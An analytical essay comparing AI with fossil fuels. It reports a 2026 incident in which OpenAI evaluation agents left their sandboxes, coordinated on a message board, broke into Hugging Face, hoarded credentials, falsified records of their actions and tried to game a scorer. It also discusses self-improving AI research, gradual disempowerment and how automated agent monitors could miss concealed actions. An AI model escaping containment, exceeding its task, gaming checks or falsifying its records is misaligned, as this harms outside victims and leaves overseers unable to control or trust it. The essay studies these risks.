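Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that someone can coherently accept the economic argument without the safety one. Their safety argument is that people can keep control of an AI system even if its goals differ from their own, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Researchers can test that claim by studying how AI systems behave, but not by using figures on adoption and earnings.

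## Incident reports and research automation: where AI acts unlike a fuel

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents got out of an experiment at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers. Fuels don't act on their own, so this seems to be a clear difference between AI and a fuel. People who doubt the comparison point to three more differences: AI helps build its own successors, it may replace the workers whom earlier machines made more valuable, and it may do harm faster than anyone can correct it. All four are relevant to whether AI's harms will stay smaller than its gains, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

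### Agents that left their tasks

OpenAI was measuring how good several of its models were at hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to 12 May, when an agent in an earlier training run left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents used that service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Engineers rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, which happened to erase the messages, but within days the agents had a new message board.

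On 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to several of its systems and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 agents joined the attack.

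Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to get the answers without doing the work. But they predicted in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, and Wijk and colleagues think that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Breaking into Hugging Face was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the agents got their answers.

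Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. One waited until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data. Some agents collected access and passwords that might help the group later, whether or not their own tasks needed them, which is roughly what the idea of instrumental convergence predicts. Agents also worked on falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators evaluated contained small falsified parts.

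The problem is unlikely to stay at OpenAI, which expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

OpenAI's best defence is that this was a test and did little harm. The company had asked the agents to hack something, and it ran them with weaker safeguards than its customers get. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

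The safeguards seem to help a great deal, but a company has to test a model before it knows which ones the model needs, so the model is least guarded when people know least about it. A hundredfold improvement may also be too little at a large scale. If, hypothetically, one run in ten went wrong without safeguards, one in 1,000 would go wrong with them, and a company that ran a million such tasks would still have 1,000 failures. The absence of malice is not very reassuring either, because Russell and others never assumed that malice was necessary. They worried that a system would pursue its given objective by means its makers did not intend, as happened here.

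The comparison with fossil fuels fails here because coal is passive, which made its harms easier to manage, and the agents of 2026 were not passive. But it is a much longer step from this incident to human extinction. The attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. To endanger everyone, a system would have to keep going after people noticed it and tried to stop it, and it would need a way to kill on an enormous scale. The incident did not test whether the agents could do either. It also can't be used to estimate a probability, because the 700 agents came from a test full of impossible tasks, which is an unrepresentative sample of what agents do.

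### AI that helps to build AI

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own research its AI system, Claude, now does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It leads or collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it does none of the work fully autonomously, from spotting a problem to putting the solution into use.

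Anthropic measured this striking rise itself, using internal records such as Slack messages and ratings made by its own models. It may have reasons to want a high figure, which would make its product look capable, or a low one, which would make the company look careful. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes nearly all the evidence on this subject as "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The usual alternative is to test models on standard problems, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tests may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

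The share of the work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, AI may not be improving twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments. People also have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the slowest step.

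What matters for the long run is whether the process can feed itself. Better AI speeds up research, research finds better methods, and better methods produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong each link would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if the companies never hired another researcher or bought another chip. Their condition is:

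return to research × research gained per unit of ability × ability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. By one estimate, it triples every year. Research effort has also roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. Ability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. The last term is about 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

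Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 per cent for each additional point a model scores. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear effect on engineers' speed. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

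When efficiency triples, models gain about 7 points. Each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, so the total gain multiplies it by about 1.9. But efficiency has been tripling only because research effort tripled as well. A 1.9-fold increase is too small to keep up that pace, so progress would slow down without more people or chips.

This answer is reassuring only if the inputs are right, and changing one of them can reverse it. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point is worth about 4 per cent, far below the threshold. But one estimate they list has efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the feedback would already be sustaining itself. The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025,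 and they expect the latest points to be worth more than earlier ones.

Even a real acceleration could fizzle out. If a piece of software already runs at half its theoretical top speed, AI can at most double its speed. AI may also get better at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, without improving much at anything else. A METR note (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, finds no overwhelming reason to expect a fizzle and says that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

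Defenders of the comparison with fossil fuels can point out that coal also helped to mine coal. Newcomen's engines pumped water out of the pits, which let miners dig deeper and bring up more coal for the engines to burn. Cunningham and colleagues accept that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement on some definition. But the strength of this feedback varies widely. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found it far too weak to sustain itself, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. It was weaker still in coal, if Clark and Jacks are right that productivity in the mines grew by only 0.1 per cent a year. Newcomen's engines could pump water, but James Watt had to design a better engine, whereas AI is beginning to help with the design of better AI.

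For now, the difference from coal is one of degree. It would become a difference in kind if the feedback passed the threshold, and outsiders might not know when that had happened. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its successor might make it harder for people to keep control. The percentage of research a company automates does not measure that danger, since the resulting system could be safe even if all the research were automated, or dangerous if only a tenth were.

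### Growth without workers

Most economists expect AI to add a percentage point or two to yearly growth at best. A minority take seriously the possibility of "explosive" growth, usually defined as 30 per cent a year or more. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3 per cent a year, and in less than three at 30 per cent.

The argument for it starts from a limit on ordinary machinery. If a country doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, its output falls well short of doubling, because nobody is free to run the extra machines. In a standard model where workers receive two thirds of income, output rises by 26 per cent (2^⅓ = 1.26). Earlier machines therefore made workers scarcer relative to machines and, in the end, better paid. If AI and robots could do everything workers do, a country could build its workforce along with its machines, and doubling both would double output.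 Some of the new AI workers would be researchers, whose discoveries would make the next doubling come sooner.

Tom Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), argues that something similar has happened before. For most of history, more food allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more food. Growth was extremely slow but sped up over the millennia. The loop broke in the nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy could build more AI. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and found most of them unlikely to settle the matter. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be very confident of it.

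The strongest objections concern problems that AI's intelligence cannot quickly solve. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, the world would need about 14 times as much energy after ten years, along with the mines, power lines and factories to supply and use it. Efficiency could reduce that, but probably not by a factor of 14. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 2026 that a shortage of intelligence isn't the main limit on growth, and that materials, energy and politics would still limit it however intelligent machines became. For example, a government may know how to build a railway and still not manage to build it in twenty years.

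There is already some evidence for the political limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. Slow adoption by firms is another limit. They also cite a large survey in which executives expect AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

Fukuyama's argument makes 30 per cent global growth look unlikely for some time. It is less convincing for a single country whose government removes the obstacles. It also gives little reassurance about AI's dangers, because bad politics can delay a railway or a vaccine factory but would not delay malicious software.

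AI could also replace workers without making the economy grow much. Carvalho (2025) explores this case in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* and considers it unlikely but terrible. He says that when industrial machines took over physical tasks, people moved to work that needed thought. AI is now moving into that work too, and there may be no more advanced work for people to move to. He adds that people who expect to compete with AI may stop learning difficult skills, so that human ability falls while AI's rises, and GDP could then shrink.

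Past machines could each do only a few things, so people had to do the rest, and new jobs have always appeared despite repeated predictions of the end of work. An AI system that could do any new job as soon as it arose would break that pattern. No such system exists yet, so this difference from fossil fuels is still a forecast. If it comes true, history will be a poor guide, since the workers of the 1840s eventually shared in the gains from coal partly because mill owners needed them.

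### Gradual disempowerment

That dependence raised wages, and it also had political effects. Carvalho argues that governments created pensions, public schools and unemployment insurance largely to head off the revolutions that industry had made likely, and that the rich and powerful would have less reason to keep these programs if they no longer needed anybody's labour. This argument is close to the "intelligence curse", but other writers go further and doubt that even the rich and powerful would stay in charge.

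*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. In this account, companies, governments and culture serve people's interests tolerably well partly because they cannot work without people. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse an order, and audiences can ignore a bad film. Each time an organisation replaces a person with AI, it needs people a little less. Managers who refused to make the switch would lose business to those who made it, so the process could continue even if everybody involved disliked where it was going. The effects would also spread, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their money to influence the laws and the news. After some decades, people might own and decide very little, and have no way to regain what they had lost.

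Critics think this underrates what people could do with obedient AI. If the systems really did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask them where events were heading and tell them to prevent a bad outcome. Voters could tax the companies. A gradual process would also give people time to notice and object. Pensioners produce very little of a rich country's output, but they still have political influence.

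The example of pensioners helps the critics less than it seems, because pensioners keep their influence in a system where working people expect to become pensioners and human officials count the votes. The point about obedient AI is stronger, but it applies to each owner separately. A shipping company's AI could warn it that everyone was automating too fast, but the company would still lose money if it stopped alone. The real disagreement is whether voters could stop all the companies together, which depends on voters acting while they still have bargaining power.

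Carbon dioxide is a discouraging precedent here, because it also built up gradually, through choices that made sense to each person, even though voters could see it happening. So the history of fossil fuels is useful on this question after all, and it supports the pessimists. But the thesis depends on AI becoming able to do nearly all the work, and this history can't show whether that will ever happen.

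Some people think talk of AI taking over distracts from a nearer problem. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger is the people who control the software. Carvalho partly agrees, because he thinks rule by a few people with AI might not be much better than a catastrophe caused by AI.

### Days instead of decades

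London had coal smoke for centuries before Parliament did much about it, and carbon dioxide has been building up since the first steam engines. By contrast, the agents at OpenAI set up their new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face on 11 July, eight days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

People were slow to recognise the problem. An OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not grasp what that meant. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause whatever set it off unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also isolated the model mainly responsible and suspended some of its training. This response was much faster than the response to leaded petrol, but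 it was incomplete, since in late August some of OpenAI's research systems still needed further upgrades before work on them could resume.

Harm that shows up quickly is arguably better than harm that shows up slowly, because people have a chance to learn from it before they build an economy around its cause. People ignored carbon dioxide because they couldn't see its effects, whereas a break-in has a date, a victim and a culprit. In Gans's model, the chance to learn early is a reason to adopt a technology sooner.

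That is right for any harm that people can recover from, such as the July attack, after which Hugging Face could replace its passwords. Speed becomes a disadvantage when the first serious failure is too large to repair, because then nobody gets to use the lesson. Whether AI differs from fossil fuels in a way that matters here therefore depends on how bad a fast failure could be. One of the outside investigators, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Calling it a major warning shot seems fair, and OpenAI uses the same phrase, but the suggestion that it might be the last is a guess about how quickly AI will improve.

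People also can't check agents' work as fast as the agents do it, so they have handed much of the monitoring to software. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These figures show that Anthropic is monitoring its agents, but not how much the monitors missed. The figures would look the same if a system had learned to hide its actions well.

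Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place. Later in the year, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself and said the industry should do something "meaningfully different." Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to.
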